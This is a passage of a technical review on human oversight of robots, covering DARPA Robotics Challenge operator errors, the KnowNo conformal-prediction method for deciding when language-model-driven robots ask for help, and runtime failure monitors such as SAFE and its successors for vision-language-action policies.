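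Team ViGIR came sixteenth in the final with three points. Team Hector, which used the same high-level software on a different robot, scored one. *Collaborative Autonomy Between High-level Behaviors and Human Operators for Remote Manipulation Tasks* (Romay, Kohlbrecher and colleagues, 2016) describes FlexBE as more versatile than the scripts IHMC used, but acknowledges that IHMC's approach was highly effective. IHMC completed all eight tasks. The ranking is weak evidence about the software because it also depends on the hardware. According to Atkeson and colleagues, an Atlas ran for hours or at most days between failures. Still, nothing in the final suggests that being able to rewrite a behaviour mattered more than having a well-rehearsed one.

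FlexBE is still available, and its current documentation still describes editing during a run. Conner (2023), in *FlexBE*, presented the software for ROS 2, the successor to ROS.

### Moving a model over the picture

The robot can handle many mismatches by performing the same steps in a different place, such as when a handle is lower than expected. NASA's Johnson Space Center team did this with affordance templates, which Romay and colleagues describe. An affordance is an action that an object allows a person or robot to perform, such as turning a valve.

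The template is a three-dimensional model of the object, with a series of hand positions attached. The operator places the model over the robot's sensor data and adjusts its size until it matches the real valve or door. The hand positions move and scale with the model, so the stored motion fits the real object. The operator can then have the robot move its hand through the positions in either direction.

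Romay and colleagues used a similar model but did not store the hand's path. In their system, the operator or a FlexBE behaviour requests an action such as "turn", and motion-planning software works out how the arm should move. This suits run-time editing because a person can correct the door's position while the behaviour continues to control the sequence of actions.

A template is quicker to adjust than a state machine and leaves less room for programming mistakes, but it helps only if the stored action is the right one. If the action for opening a door lacks an unlocking step, the robot will not unlock the door, even if the model of the door is perfectly placed. The teams needed both kinds of correction, as well as others. Atkeson and colleagues found that operators wanted to switch quickly between moving single joints, choosing a grasp or footstep, and starting a whole task.

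### Operator error

Atkeson and colleagues gathered the teams' own accounts of the final and reviewed the videos. Each of the top six teams had made a major operator error that led to a fall, a reset, a long delay or a failed task. Bugs also contributed to problems for IHMC, MIT and WPI-CMU, despite extensive testing, including on replicas of the course.

Most of the researchers belonged to WPI-CMU, and they wanted to settle an argument about speed. Carnegie Mellon's other entry, CHIMP, moved on tracks and was not supposed to fall. It fell anyway, while WPI-CMU's two-legged Atlas stayed upright. CHIMP's operators had tried to be fast, whereas WPI-CMU's had tried only to complete the tasks and finished their first run about 30 seconds before time ran out. The researchers found no evidence that any robot fell because it moved too quickly. Time pressure caused problems by leading operators to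 make mistakes.

They concluded that better interaction between people and robots was the most cost-effective way to improve performance. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that operator error mattered. Teams reported on themselves, and if all of the best six made serious mistakes, such mistakes cannot explain why those six did better than the rest. *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (Norton, Ober and colleagues, 2017) compared the teams' methods with their results. Better performance was associated with a good balance between the operator's abilities and the robot's, and with several displays that combined sensor data from different viewpoints.

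*NO FALLS, NO RESETS*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, describes WPI-CMU's main precaution, which was software that stopped the robot when it detected a likely disaster so that a remote operator could intervene. During the drilling task, the software froze the robot as it was pushing itself over, and an operator moved it back to a stable posture. Monitoring the robot's centre of mass usually gave a warning too late, and monitoring the centre of pressure under its feet caused too many false alarms, so the team used an estimate that also took into account the robot's speed and any outside forces on it. IHMC gave its operators warnings on screen and by sound.

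For future interfaces, Atkeson and colleagues recommended no typing, no check boxes and as few choices as possible, perhaps just a large green button to go and a much larger red one to stop. A state-machine editor fits poorly with this advice because it gives an operator more to read, type and decide just when the robot is in trouble. Schillinger had recognised this danger and recommended several operators, so that one could edit the behaviour while another watched the robot.

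## KnowNo: a robot that asks before it acts

In FlexBE, a developer decided in advance which steps needed an operator's approval. Deciding in advance is harder for a household robot that takes instructions in ordinary language, because whether an instruction is clear can depend on what is in the kitchen. "Place the bowl in the microwave" is clear if there is one bowl on the counter. If there are two and one is metal, a wrong guess could damage the microwave or start a fire.

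Large language models can turn such instructions into robot actions, but they often propose a wrong action as confidently as a right one. Some robots that used these models could already ask for help because their designers had put examples of asking into the model's prompt, but this gave the designers little control over how often the robot asked or how often it was wrong. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a method that lets the user choose an acceptable error rate and calculates from it how uncertain the robot must be before it asks. Much of the later work on when robots should ask starts from this method.

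### A multiple-choice question

KnowNo turns each decision into a multiple-choice question:

1. Software describes the scene to the language model in text, listing the objects the camera has detected, the instruction and a few worked examples from other scenes.
2. The model writes four different actions the robot might take next.
3. The software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and shuffles the order.
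4. The software asks the model for the letter of the correct option and reads off the probability the model gives each letter. These probabilities are the confidence scores.
5. KnowNo keeps every option whose score reaches a threshold. If exactly one is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

The letters matter because a language model tends to give a long sentence a lower probability than a short one, even if both describe the same action. When Ren and colleagues scored whole sentences, a simulated robot given vague numbers, such as "a few blocks", asked for help in every trial, compared with 79% of trials when they scored letters.

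The robot asks the person to confirm one of the remaining options, and software can reword this request as an ordinary question, such as "Do you like peanut butter or not?" The robot then carries out the chosen action using a skill it already has. The kitchen robot in the experiments used a learned controller for most picking, placing and drawer-opening, and scripts for harder jobs such as putting a bowl in the microwave.

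### Where the threshold comes from

KnowNo sets its threshold using conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past examples to guarantee an error rate, provided new cases resemble the old ones. The examples are scenes for which a person has marked the correct option. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples. Labelling them took about an hour and a half for single actions and four hours for tasks with several steps.

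Each example's score is 1 minus the model's confidence in the correct option. A confidence of 0.25, for instance, gives a score of 0.75, so a high score means the model did badly on that scene.

The next step is to sort the scores from lowest to highest and pick one near the top. With N examples and an acceptable error rate e, its rank is

⌈(N + 1)(1 − e)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. For 400 examples and an error rate of 15%, this is 401 × 0.85 = 340.85, so the rank is 341. If the 341st score is q, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 − q. Suppose q is 0.80. The threshold is then 0.20.

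This works because a new scene comes from the same source as the 400 examples, so the score of its correct option is equally likely to take any of 401 places in the ranking. The chance that this score is no higher than the 341st example's is at least 341 in 401, or just over 85%. In that case, the model's confidence in the correct option is at least 0.20, and the option stays on the list.

This argument holds even if the model's confidences are inaccurate. A poor model gives correct options low confidence, which raises the scores of the examples, lowers the threshold and leaves more options on the list, so the robot asks more often. Ren and colleagues saw this when they replaced Google's PaLM 2 with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the letters D and E. The robot's plans were still correct 87% of the time, but it needed help with 86% of tasks, up from 67%.

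### Two bowls

Suppose there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter and the threshold is 0.20. The model might give these confidences:

| Option | "Place the bowl in the microwave" | "Place the plastic bowl in the microwave" |
|---|---|---|
| Put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Put the metal bowl in the microwave | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| Put the plastic bowl next to the microwave | 0.08 | 0.03 |
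| An option not listed here | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Put the metal bowl next to the microwave | 0.05 | 0.01 |

After the vague instruction, both bowls pass the threshold, so the robot asks which one to use. Only the plastic bowl passes after the clear instruction, so the robot acts without asking.

A user who accepts an error rate of only 5% moves the cut to rank 381. If the score there is 0.93, the threshold falls to 0.07. Four options now pass for the vague instruction, so the person has a longer list to read, but still only one passes for the clear instruction.

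### What the guarantee covers

KnowNo guarantees that the correct action will be among the remaining options in at least 85% of new scenes. It guarantees that the robot will complete the task at that rate only if the person always picks the correct option and the robot's skills always work. If the correct action is not among the options, the person can stop the robot, but the task counts as a failure.

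The 85% target is an average over all scenes, including those in which the robot asks for help. Suppose the robot asks in 60 of 100 scenes and gets the right answer each time, but acts alone in the other 40 and is wrong in 15. It has met its target, although more than a third of its unassisted decisions were wrong. The guarantee also doesn't limit how serious those 15 mistakes are, so all of them could involve metal in a microwave.

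The average is also taken over every set of 400 examples that someone might have collected, so the rate for a particular set may be below 85%. Ren and colleagues therefore made the rule stricter, so that 99 sets in 100 would give at least 85%. With 400 examples, this moves the cut from rank 341 to about rank 357, and the robot asks some extra questions.

Tasks with several steps need a further change, because mistakes accumulate. If each of three independent steps were right 85% of the time, the whole task would succeed only 61% of the time. Real steps are not independent, since each action changes the scene for the next. KnowNo treats a whole task as one example and scores it by the lowest confidence the model assigned to the correct action at any step. The resulting threshold applies at every step. If the correct action passes at the step with the lowest confidence, it passes at all the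 others, so the 85% applies to the whole task.

Sometimes several actions are acceptable, as when a person asks for a soda and would take either a Coke or a Sprite. KnowNo then calibrates on the acceptable action the model is most confident in. The guarantee holds over several steps only if the person also chooses the acceptable option that the model ranked highest, so the robot presents the options from highest to lowest confidence.

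### When none of the options fits

If all four of the model's suggestions are wrong, the correct choice is "an option not listed here". If that option passes the threshold, the person can supply the missing action. The robot must also ask when only that option passes, because it has no action to carry out.

This helps if the robot has a suitable skill that the model failed to suggest. If the skill is missing, the robot can't carry out the person's answer. A person can tell the kitchen robot to peel an orange, but somebody still has to write or teach that skill. KnowNo has no process for writing new skills or approving them for use. Ren and colleagues suggest that a household robot could collect its calibration examples from its own user, which would change when it asks for help but wouldn't give it new skills.

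### Toy food and an office kitchen

Ren and colleagues first tested KnowNo on a simulated table with coloured blocks and bowls, running 200 trials per method for each kind of ambiguity. With a target of 85%, KnowNo came closer to the target overall than any alternative. It asked for help in 18% of trials when the instruction used an unusual name, such as "receptacle" for a bowl, and in 69% when the instruction gave a vague position, such as "next to".

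The researchers mainly compared KnowNo with Simple Set, which adds options in order of confidence until their combined confidence passes a chosen level. In simulation, KnowNo needed up to 24 percentage points less help for the same success rate. The researchers then compared the two on real robots, adjusting Simple Set so that both methods would produce equally good plans. A robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes, which the model knew only in part. A mobile robot in an office kitchen fetched, stored and threw away objects.

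| Test | Method | Correct plan | Task completed | Help needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy food, target 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| | No help | 41% | 38% | None |
| Kitchen, target 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| | No help | 62% | 51% | None |

Robots succeeded much more often when they could ask for help, and KnowNo succeeded as often as Simple Set while asking fewer questions. It still interrupted the person at least once in 92% of the 50 toy-food trials. The researchers had deliberately included many ambiguous instructions, so a robot in an ordinary home might ask less often.

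The kitchen robot had a correct plan in 87% of tasks but completed only 76%, because its skills worked about 86% of the time. KnowNo checks the choice of action before the robot moves, so detecting a bowl that slips out of the gripper requires a runtime monitor. The guarantee also holds only if the text describes the scene correctly. In the toy-food test, the camera software often confused the peanut butter with the meat patty, so the researchers avoided putting the two on the table together.

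One kitchen trial counted as a success without help, although the robot should have asked. The robot was told to put the soda in the drawer, but there were two, a top one and a middle one. Only the top drawer passed the threshold, so the robot did not ask which one the person meant. Ren and colleagues attribute this to a bias in the language model towards top drawers. The person happened to mean the top drawer, but if they had meant the middle one, the robot would have put the soda in the wrong place.

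### Judging the questions

*Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac, 2024) argued that success rates and help rates are not enough to judge a planner. A robot told to bring a soda might ask whether the person wants Coke, Sprite or an apple. The correct answer is on the list, so the trial counts as a success, but the question shows that the planner has misunderstood the request. A low help rate can also mislead, because a robot should ask whenever an instruction is ambiguous.

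They also proposed measuring the overask rate, which is the share of clear instructions about which the robot asks anyway, and the overstep rate, which is the share of its unassisted decisions that are wrong. In the example of 100 scenes above, the overstep rate was more than a third. They also counted how often the robot would carry out an unsafe action without asking and how often its questions included unsafe options.

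Liang and colleagues' planner reasons about the options before scoring them. They first had a language model explain why the correct answers to 400 example tasks were correct. For a new instruction, the planner retrieves the three most similar examples and explains which options are possible and safe before applying the conformal threshold. They report that this reduced unnecessary questions while keeping the statistical guarantee. It could also lead the robot to leave the metal bowl out of the options it offers the user, since microwaving metal is unsafe.

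*CoFineLLM* (2025) tackles the same problem by training the language model to leave fewer options on the list without losing the guarantee. It reports lower help rates than the methods it was compared with. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) applies conformal prediction to a model that uses images and text to check a robot's possible actions. Its calibration penalises the model for leaving out any suitable option, so that the robot asks about all the plausible choices instead of guessing what the user meant. This is meant for cases like the two drawers, but it will tend to produce longer lists.

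### Unfamiliar scenes

The guarantee depends on new scenes coming from the same source as the examples. Statisticians call such data exchangeable, meaning that reordering the old and new cases would not change their joint probability. A robot calibrated in one office kitchen may not meet its target in another, or in the same kitchen after someone buys new equipment. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), which uses conformal prediction to detect failures in two-armed robots, warns that hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in operators' behaviour can make the promised error rates wrong. It recommends adjusting or recalculating the thresholds for robots in long-term use.

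This is a serious limitation for a robot that has to recognise novel situations, since those are unlike its examples. If the model is unsure in a strange scene, the robot will probably ask for help. But the model may also be confidently wrong, and the calculation does not rule this out. KnowNo is therefore better suited to handling ambiguous requests in familiar surroundings than to detecting that the surroundings have changed. Some versions of conformal prediction tolerate a limited difference between old and new scenes, but someone has to decide in advance how large that difference may be.

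### Wrong answers and missing confidences

The experiments assumed that the person always answered correctly. This seems optimistic given Fong's volunteers, one of whom set a temperature limit very high to avoid further questions. In the kitchen, the robot had a correct plan in 87% of tasks and asked for help with 67% of them. If one answer in twenty had been wrong, the 87% could have fallen by more than three points, to below the target. A wrong answer early in a longer task also creates scenes unlike those in the examples, where every earlier action was correct.

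KnowNo needs the probabilities behind the model's answer, which not every provider makes available. One substitute is to ask the model the question many times and count how often it gives each answer. Ren and colleagues tried this with 20 different prompts per decision. It worked well at lower success targets but took 20 times as much computing, and in some scenes the model never chose the correct option.

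Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) concluded in *AmbiK* that the probabilities, even when available, are probably an inadequate measure of uncertainty. They tested KnowNo and two related methods on 1,000 pairs of kitchen instructions. The instructions in each pair are almost the same, but one leaves something open, such as which of two mugs to pour the coffee into. A good planner should ask which mug the person prefers, but not whether to wash vegetables for a salad, which most people would take for granted. All the methods had difficulty, including LofreeCP, which does not need the probabilities. KnowNo's guarantee holds even if its confidences are poor, but robots may then have to ask many pointless questions to meet their targets. The models tested, from GPT-3.5 to Llama 3, are now old, so newer ones may do better.

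### Robots that ask each other first

A team of robots has far more options than a single robot. In *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction*, Wang, He and Kantaros (2024) simulated household robots that each had 28 possible actions. Two robots have 784 combinations of actions, and 15 have about 5 × 10²¹, which is far too many to score.

In their planner, S-ATLAS, the robots choose actions in turn, each taking the earlier choices into account. If more than one action passes the threshold for a robot, it can ask its teammates to choose again in a different order. If more than one still passes after a set number of attempts, the robot asks a person. As in KnowNo, the threshold comes from the least confident step, so the guarantee covers the whole team's mission.

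With GPT-3.5 and a target of 90%, S-ATLAS planned about 95% of 110 test missions correctly and needed a person's help with 4.4% of decisions. Raising the target to 95% almost doubled the help rate, to 8.1%. Wang and colleagues also used a smaller model, Llama 3 8B, to compare S-ATLAS with a KnowNo-style planner that scored every combination for two robots. At a target of 90%, S-ATLAS needed help with 8% of decisions, while the other planner needed help with 30%.

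These low rates are not directly comparable with KnowNo's because the missions were worded more clearly. The rates are also per decision, so at 4.4% a mission with 20 decisions would still produce about one question on average. In these tests, robots that were unsure always asked a person, without consulting each other first. Wang and colleagues tested reordering separately in five missions where a robot had been unsure, and it removed the doubt in two.

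### Experts wait longer before stepping in

KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the help a robot asks for is useful. Two studies led by researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, examined this assumption using robots that explore unfamiliar ground. A person helps by placing a waypoint on a map, and the robot drives there before continuing alone.

In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2025) had 27 people supervise a simulated robot in four tunnels. Eleven were novices, eleven had some experience and five had a lot. The robot's movements were recorded in advance, so everyone saw the same difficulties, such as a dead end or a narrow passage where the robot got stuck. Participants could intervene once in each tunnel by setting a new waypoint. When they did, the recording stopped, and the researchers later simulated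 what the robot would have done with that waypoint.

Novices often intervened as soon as the robot stalled, while more experienced participants gave it time to free itself. The robot explored more ground after their help than it would have alone, but help from novices made no significant difference. In one tunnel, the robot did better without anyone's help. Its only serious mistake there came near the end, when it turned back into a passage it had already explored, and few participants noticed.

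Even so, the novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, compared with 6.8 for the most experienced group and 4.2 for the group in between, although only 19 of the 27 participants gave a rating. Most participants, especially novices, preferred the robot to ask for help.

These results are tentative because the study included only five experts. The analysis also appears to treat each person's four tunnels as four independent observations, which would make the differences between groups look more certain than they are. Still, Jiang and colleagues give a reason to let the robot start the conversation when its supervisor is inexperienced, since a novice deciding alone may interrupt a robot that was about to recover.

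### Learning when help is worth having

*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) presents software that makes this decision by estimating how much progress the robot would make alone and how much a person's help would add. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards, on records of 134 simulated explorations. The software received a reward when help led the robot to new ground. It received a penalty when help achieved nothing, or when nobody answered a request and the robot then managed alone.

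Twenty people, mostly novices, then each supervised a real four-legged Spot robot outdoors for three ten-minute sessions. While supervising, they also checked whether the robot had correctly identified objects in its photographs. In one session, the robot never asked for help. In another, it asked according to fixed rules, for example when it had moved less than four centimetres in over 12 seconds. In the third, the learned software triggered its requests. The order of the sessions varied between participants.

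| Average result | No requests | Fixed rules | Learned requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Requests for help | None | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Requests followed by help and progress | None | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

With the learned software, the robot explored about 14% more ground than with fixed rules and asked over a third less often. Participants also reported a lower workload than in either of the other sessions. Their trust in the robot did not differ significantly between sessions, and neither did their ratings of how useful the two kinds of request were. Several participants said requests helped most when they were busy with the photographs and had stopped watching the robot.

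A robot that makes progress after asking for help might have recovered anyway, so the researchers replayed 40 moments in simulation with and without help. The robot explored 7.7 square metres more with help, which suggests that much of the benefit was real. However, the simulated helpers always responded immediately, unlike real ones.

The learned software has no guaranteed error rate, and Jiang and colleagues tested it on only one kind of task. KnowNo has a guarantee but does not factor in whether the person is likely to answer well. Neither method accounts for how busy the person is at that moment, which matters more when a small staff answers requests from a whole fleet, as at Waymo.

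## SAFE and its successors: detecting failure while the robot moves

KnowNo's check ends before the robot moves. Once it is moving, a runtime monitor has to detect failures, which is harder when a neural network controls the motion.

### No error message

Curiosity's drill stopped when a sensor reading crossed a limit, and a node in a behaviour tree returns "failure" when its skill doesn't work. A VLA policy has no such signal, because none of its possible outputs means "unable to continue". It produces a short series of motions, takes in new camera images and produces the next series. In a novel situation it still produces motions, and the robot carries them out.

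*SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of the result. A simulated arm controlled by OpenVLA, an open-source policy, missed the object it should have grasped and made the placing motion with an empty gripper. In other failed runs, the arm froze, shook on the spot or moved out of the camera's view. According to the paper, VLA policies at the time had success rates of 80% to 90% on familiar tasks, but only 30% to 60% on new ones.

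People use general-purpose policies to attempt new tasks, and the policies often succeed, so a monitor that raised an alarm at every new task would often be wrong. Some VLA policies generate motions piece by piece, as a language model generates text, and assign each piece a probability. When Gu and colleagues used these probabilities, which are similar to those KnowNo relies on, to tell failed runs from successful ones, the results were little better than guessing.

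### Erratic plans and lack of progress

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) introduced Sentinel, an earlier monitor that looks for two signs of trouble: the robot keeps changing its plan, or it makes no progress.

A policy usually plans further ahead than it acts, so successive plans overlap and can be compared. Suppose it plans 16 motions, carries out eight and plans again. The last eight motions of the old plan and the first eight of the new one cover the same moments. If the old plan takes the gripper to the left of a cup and the new one takes it to the right, the robot may be about to fail, or there may be two good ways to reach the cup and the policy is choosing between them at random. Sentinel therefore samples many plans each time and measures how much their distribution has changed.

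A robot can also fail while its plans stay consistent, for example by pulling steadily at a locked drawer. To catch this, Sentinel uses a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, to judge whether the task is progressing. The two detectors run in parallel. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a thesis with a chapter on Sentinel, calls this "divide-and-conquer" because each detector can specialise in one kind of failure.

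Both checks take time. Gu and colleagues report that the original method sampled 256 plans at each step, and that sampling even ten made two large policies 1.5 and 2.2 times slower. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) timed a different monitor based on a vision-language model at 2.3 seconds per check.

### Reading the policy's internal features

SAFE is faster because it uses numbers the policy has already calculated. The policy is a neural network, which processes its input in layers. The last layers before the output produce a long list of numbers, called features, that summarise the scene, the instruction and the planned motion. Training a small second network on these features is called probing.

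Gu and colleagues plotted the features of a policy called π0-FAST during simulated household tasks. When the robot was failing, the features fell into the same region whatever the task. In one run, they stayed outside this region until the robot dropped a pot, then moved into it.

To build the detector, the researchers ran a policy on several tasks and labelled each run as a success or a failure, without marking when the failed runs went wrong. They then trained a small network to turn the features into a failure score that is high in failed runs and low in successful ones. Training typically takes less than a minute, and calculating a score takes less than a millisecond.

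SAFE has two versions. SAFE-MLP scores each moment between 0 and 1 and adds up the scores as the run continues, so a lasting oddity raises the total much more than a brief one. SAFE-LSTM keeps a memory of the run so far and produces a single score between 0 and 1.

### A threshold that varies with time

Because SAFE-MLP adds up its numbers, the score rises even when all is well. A fixed threshold low enough to catch early trouble would raise an alarm in every long run, and one high enough to avoid this would react too late. SAFE therefore uses a different threshold at each moment t:

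threshold(t) = average score of successful runs at t + margin(t)

Suppose successful runs have an average score of 2 after ten plans and 10 after fifty, with margins of 2 and 4. Adding the margins gives thresholds of 4 and 14, so a score of 6 raises an alarm after ten plans but not after fifty.

SAFE sets the margin using conformal prediction. False alarms can accumulate over many checks, just as KnowNo's mistakes can over several steps, so SAFE also treats each whole run as one example, using only successful runs. This limits the chance that a successful run will cross the threshold at any point. If the user sets the limit at 5%, at most 5% of successful runs should cause an alarm, provided new runs resemble the examples.

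The guarantee does not cover failures. A monitor that never raised an alarm would meet any limit on false alarms and miss every failure.

### Results on unseen tasks

Gu and colleagues tested SAFE in simulation with OpenVLA, π0-FAST and a related policy, π0, and on a real Franka arm controlled by π0-FAST. The arm performed 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer, putting a lid on a pot and unfolding a cloth. The researchers collected 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each. They left three tasks out of the detector's training to test it on unfamiliar tasks, and repeated the test with different tasks left out.

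SAFE measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve (ROC-AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector 100%. In simulation, SAFE-MLP averaged 81% on tasks it had seen and 78% on unseen ones, where the best alternative reached 74%. On the real arm, it reached 87% on seen tasks but only 64% on unseen ones, meaning that it gave the successful run the higher failure score in more than a third of comparisons.

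On the real arm, the features of failed runs did not cluster in one clear region. Gu and colleagues suspect this is because the real tasks were more varied and so failed in more varied ways. If so, a detector trained on a few tasks will be weakest in new situations, where the robot most needs it.

On unseen tasks, false alarms also exceeded the limit in three of five test settings. The researchers had set the thresholds using familiar tasks.

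To judge the timing, people watched videos of failed runs and marked when they would have stepped in. SAFE-MLP often raised an alarm earlier than they did. In one simulated test, it flagged 40% of the failures right after the first time step. The robot had hardly moved by then, so the score probably reflected a difficult scene or instruction rather than a mistake. Such a warning could let a person help before anything went wrong, but it doesn't show that the monitor can detect a slipping grasp. In other failed runs, even the people watching saw nothing wrong until time ran out.

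### When the scene changes but the task does not

A robot may have to do a familiar task on a cluttered table or follow a reworded instruction. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) prepared the detector for such changes by rerunning the policy with a soft toy or a marker pen near the target, a different background or a rephrased instruction. They used these runs both to train the detector and to set its threshold.

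On a real Franka arm, this raised SAFE's ROC-AUC from 0.26 to 0.38 with π0 and from 0.55 to 0.67 with π0-FAST. These figures are not comparable with those of Gu and colleagues, because Rajaprakash and colleagues calculated ROC-AUC from nine threshold settings, using a method that gives a monitor that always raises an alarm 0 instead of the usual 0.5. A score of 0.38 is therefore not necessarily worse than guessing.

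The results are less encouraging on the other measure, the F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. With π0 on the real arm, SAFECAST scored 0.54, but raising an alarm on every run would have scored 0.73, because more than half of the runs failed. With π0-FAST, SAFECAST scored 0.81, slightly better than the 0.77 for an alarm on every run.

The real-robot tests also used few examples. To set the threshold for π0, the researchers had 14 successful runs in ordinary conditions and nine in changed ones. Under the ranking rule described for KnowNo, these 23 runs cannot support a false-alarm limit below one in 24, or about 4%. A limit of 1% needs at least 99 successful runs. Simulation can supply some of the data. A detector trained in simulation and calibrated on a few real runs did better than one that used only the real runs.

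Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not restore the formal guarantee when conditions change, and that it may still fail if nobody included that change.

### Finding the moment of failure

SAFE's training treats every moment of a failed run as a sign of failure. If a robot picks up a carrot correctly and then drops it beside the bowl, the detector learns to associate the correct grasp with failure too.

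Park and colleagues' detector, Hide-and-Seek, avoids this without anyone having to mark the mistake. Training pushes the highest score in a failed run above the highest score in a successful one, wherever it occurs. The software also finds the point where the score rises most sharply and pushes the average score after that point above the average before it. The detector can therefore give the correct grasp a low score and the drop a high one.

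The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failed runs that raised an alarm and the share of successful runs that did not. In simulation, Hide-and-Seek scored about 19 percentage points higher than an otherwise identical detector trained with the same label at every moment. On a real xArm 6 robot controlled by π0.5, a newer policy, it reached 91% on unseen tasks with cubes, against 80% for SAFE-MLP. On unseen kitchen tasks, it reached 97%, against 88% for SAFE-MLP. SAFE-MLP was slightly better on the cube tasks used in training.

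In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) cut everything after the mistake from each failed run in the training data. They reasoned that the later moments show a run that has already failed, while a monitor has to recognise one that is about to fail. Google's Gemini model labelled the time and type of each failure from video, for about one cent per failed run.

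The detector VLA-TuG is counted as catching a failure only if its alarm comes no later than the mistake. In simulated tests that required a new kind of skill, it scored 39 out of 100 for early detection, compared with 30 for SAFE-LSTM. It did no better than SAFE-LSTM when the tasks were new but the skills were familiar. On unseen tasks with a real robot, the two were almost equal, with VLA-TuG scoring 25.8 and SAFE-LSTM 25.1.

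### Judging a motion before the robot makes it

A scene can look normal just before a bad motion. For example, a gripper may be well placed above a stack of plates even though the policy's next motions would push the stack over. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) tries to estimate this risk before the robot moves.

ReAP first trains a network to rate the risk visible in the current camera image. A second network takes a compressed description of that image and the motions the policy has just proposed, and predicts the description after those motions. ReAP rates the risk of the predicted scene in the same way, and raises an alarm if either the present or the predicted risk is above its threshold.

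The prediction depends on the proposed motions. When Liu and colleagues replaced them with motions from another run of the same task, the predictor's balanced accuracy fell from 76% to 67%. In four simulated settings, the complete monitor scored up to 12.7% higher than the best alternative on a measure that rewards both correct and early alarms.

They also tested ReAP on a real robot that folded cloth, stacked plates and picked up cubes. ReAP's balanced accuracy averaged 80%, compared with 75% for SAFE-MLP, and was much higher for plates than for cloth. Predicting failures added about 14 milliseconds to the 67 the policy needed to plan. The researchers recorded the alarms but let the robot continue, so the test does not show how many failures the alarms could have prevented.

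### Why most alarms may be false

All these tests included many failures. Exactly half of Gu and colleagues' real-robot runs failed. A robot in commercial use should fail far less often, so each alarm is less likely to be correct.

Suppose a group of robots performs 20,000 tasks a day and fails 2% of them. The monitor catches 90% of failures and raises a false alarm on 5% of successful tasks. It therefore catches 360 of the 400 failures but also raises 980 false alarms on the 19,600 successful tasks, so only 27% of its alarms are correct.

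Podolinsky and colleagues give the general formula, which is an application of Bayes' rule:

share of alarms that are correct = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

Here p is the share of tasks that fail, c is the share of failures caught and f is the share of successful tasks that cause a false alarm. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different results:

| Assumption | Correct alarms a day | False alarms a day | Missed failures a day | Share of alarms correct |
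|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 360 | 980 | 40 | 27% |
| False alarms on 1% of successful tasks | 360 | 196 | 40 | 65% |
| False alarms on 15% of successful tasks | 360 | 2,940 | 40 | 11% |
| 0.5% of tasks fail | 90 | 995 | 10 | 8% |
| Half of tasks fail | 9,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 95% |

If engineers improve the policy but leave the monitor unchanged, a smaller share of its alarms will be correct. People who answer mostly false alarms may then start to ignore the alarms, just as the robot becomes reliable enough to use widely.

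The false-alarm limits used in the research are also high for commercial work. Park and colleagues averaged their results over limits of 15%, 20% and 25%, and Liu and colleagues used limits from 5% to 25%. A monitor with good balanced accuracy at a 15% limit could still be unusable in a warehouse, where Mitash and colleagues put the limit at 1%.

Podolinsky and colleagues set a target for failures caught in time as well as a limit on false alarms. If the calibration runs show that no threshold can meet both, their software doesn't return one. This happened in four to seven of 14 simulated tests, depending on the false-alarm limit. When it did return a threshold, false alarms also stayed within the limit on unseen tasks in 40% to 86% of the tests, compared with at most 21% for the older methods. These percentages are rough because there were so few tests. When the software returns no threshold,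 engineers at least learn of the problem before they rely on the monitor.

### Stop, retry or call a person

The tolerable number of false alarms depends on what each one triggers. A remote worker who can dismiss a false alarm in ten seconds would spend less than three hours a day on 980 of them. If someone has to walk to the robot and spend two minutes there each time, the same number would take about 33 hours of work, not counting queues when several robots call at once. A short pause or a second attempt is less disruptive, so a designer could let a moderately high score trigger a pause and reserve calls to people for higher scores or repeated alarms.

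The right response also depends on what is going wrong. A parcel arm that has missed its parcel can try again, but one that is tearing the packaging should lower the parcel and call a person. SAFE's score does not distinguish between these cases. VLA-TuG also chooses among ten types of failure, such as a failed grasp, a failed placement or a lack of progress. In simulated tests on unseen tasks, VLA-TuG ranked the correct type among its three most likely up to 44% more often than a baseline that always favours the most common types. Podolinsky and colleagues suggest preparing for the riskiest of the three. On the real robot's unseen tasks, however, VLA-TuG's first choice was only 8% more accurate than the baseline's.

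They also demonstrated a correction on a real arm that had to put a mushroom on a plate. Without help, the gripper missed the mushroom and hit the table. With the monitor running, an alarm paused the policy before the grasp. The researchers' correction moved the wrist camera towards the mushroom, and the policy then resumed and picked it up. They did not measure how often such corrections work.

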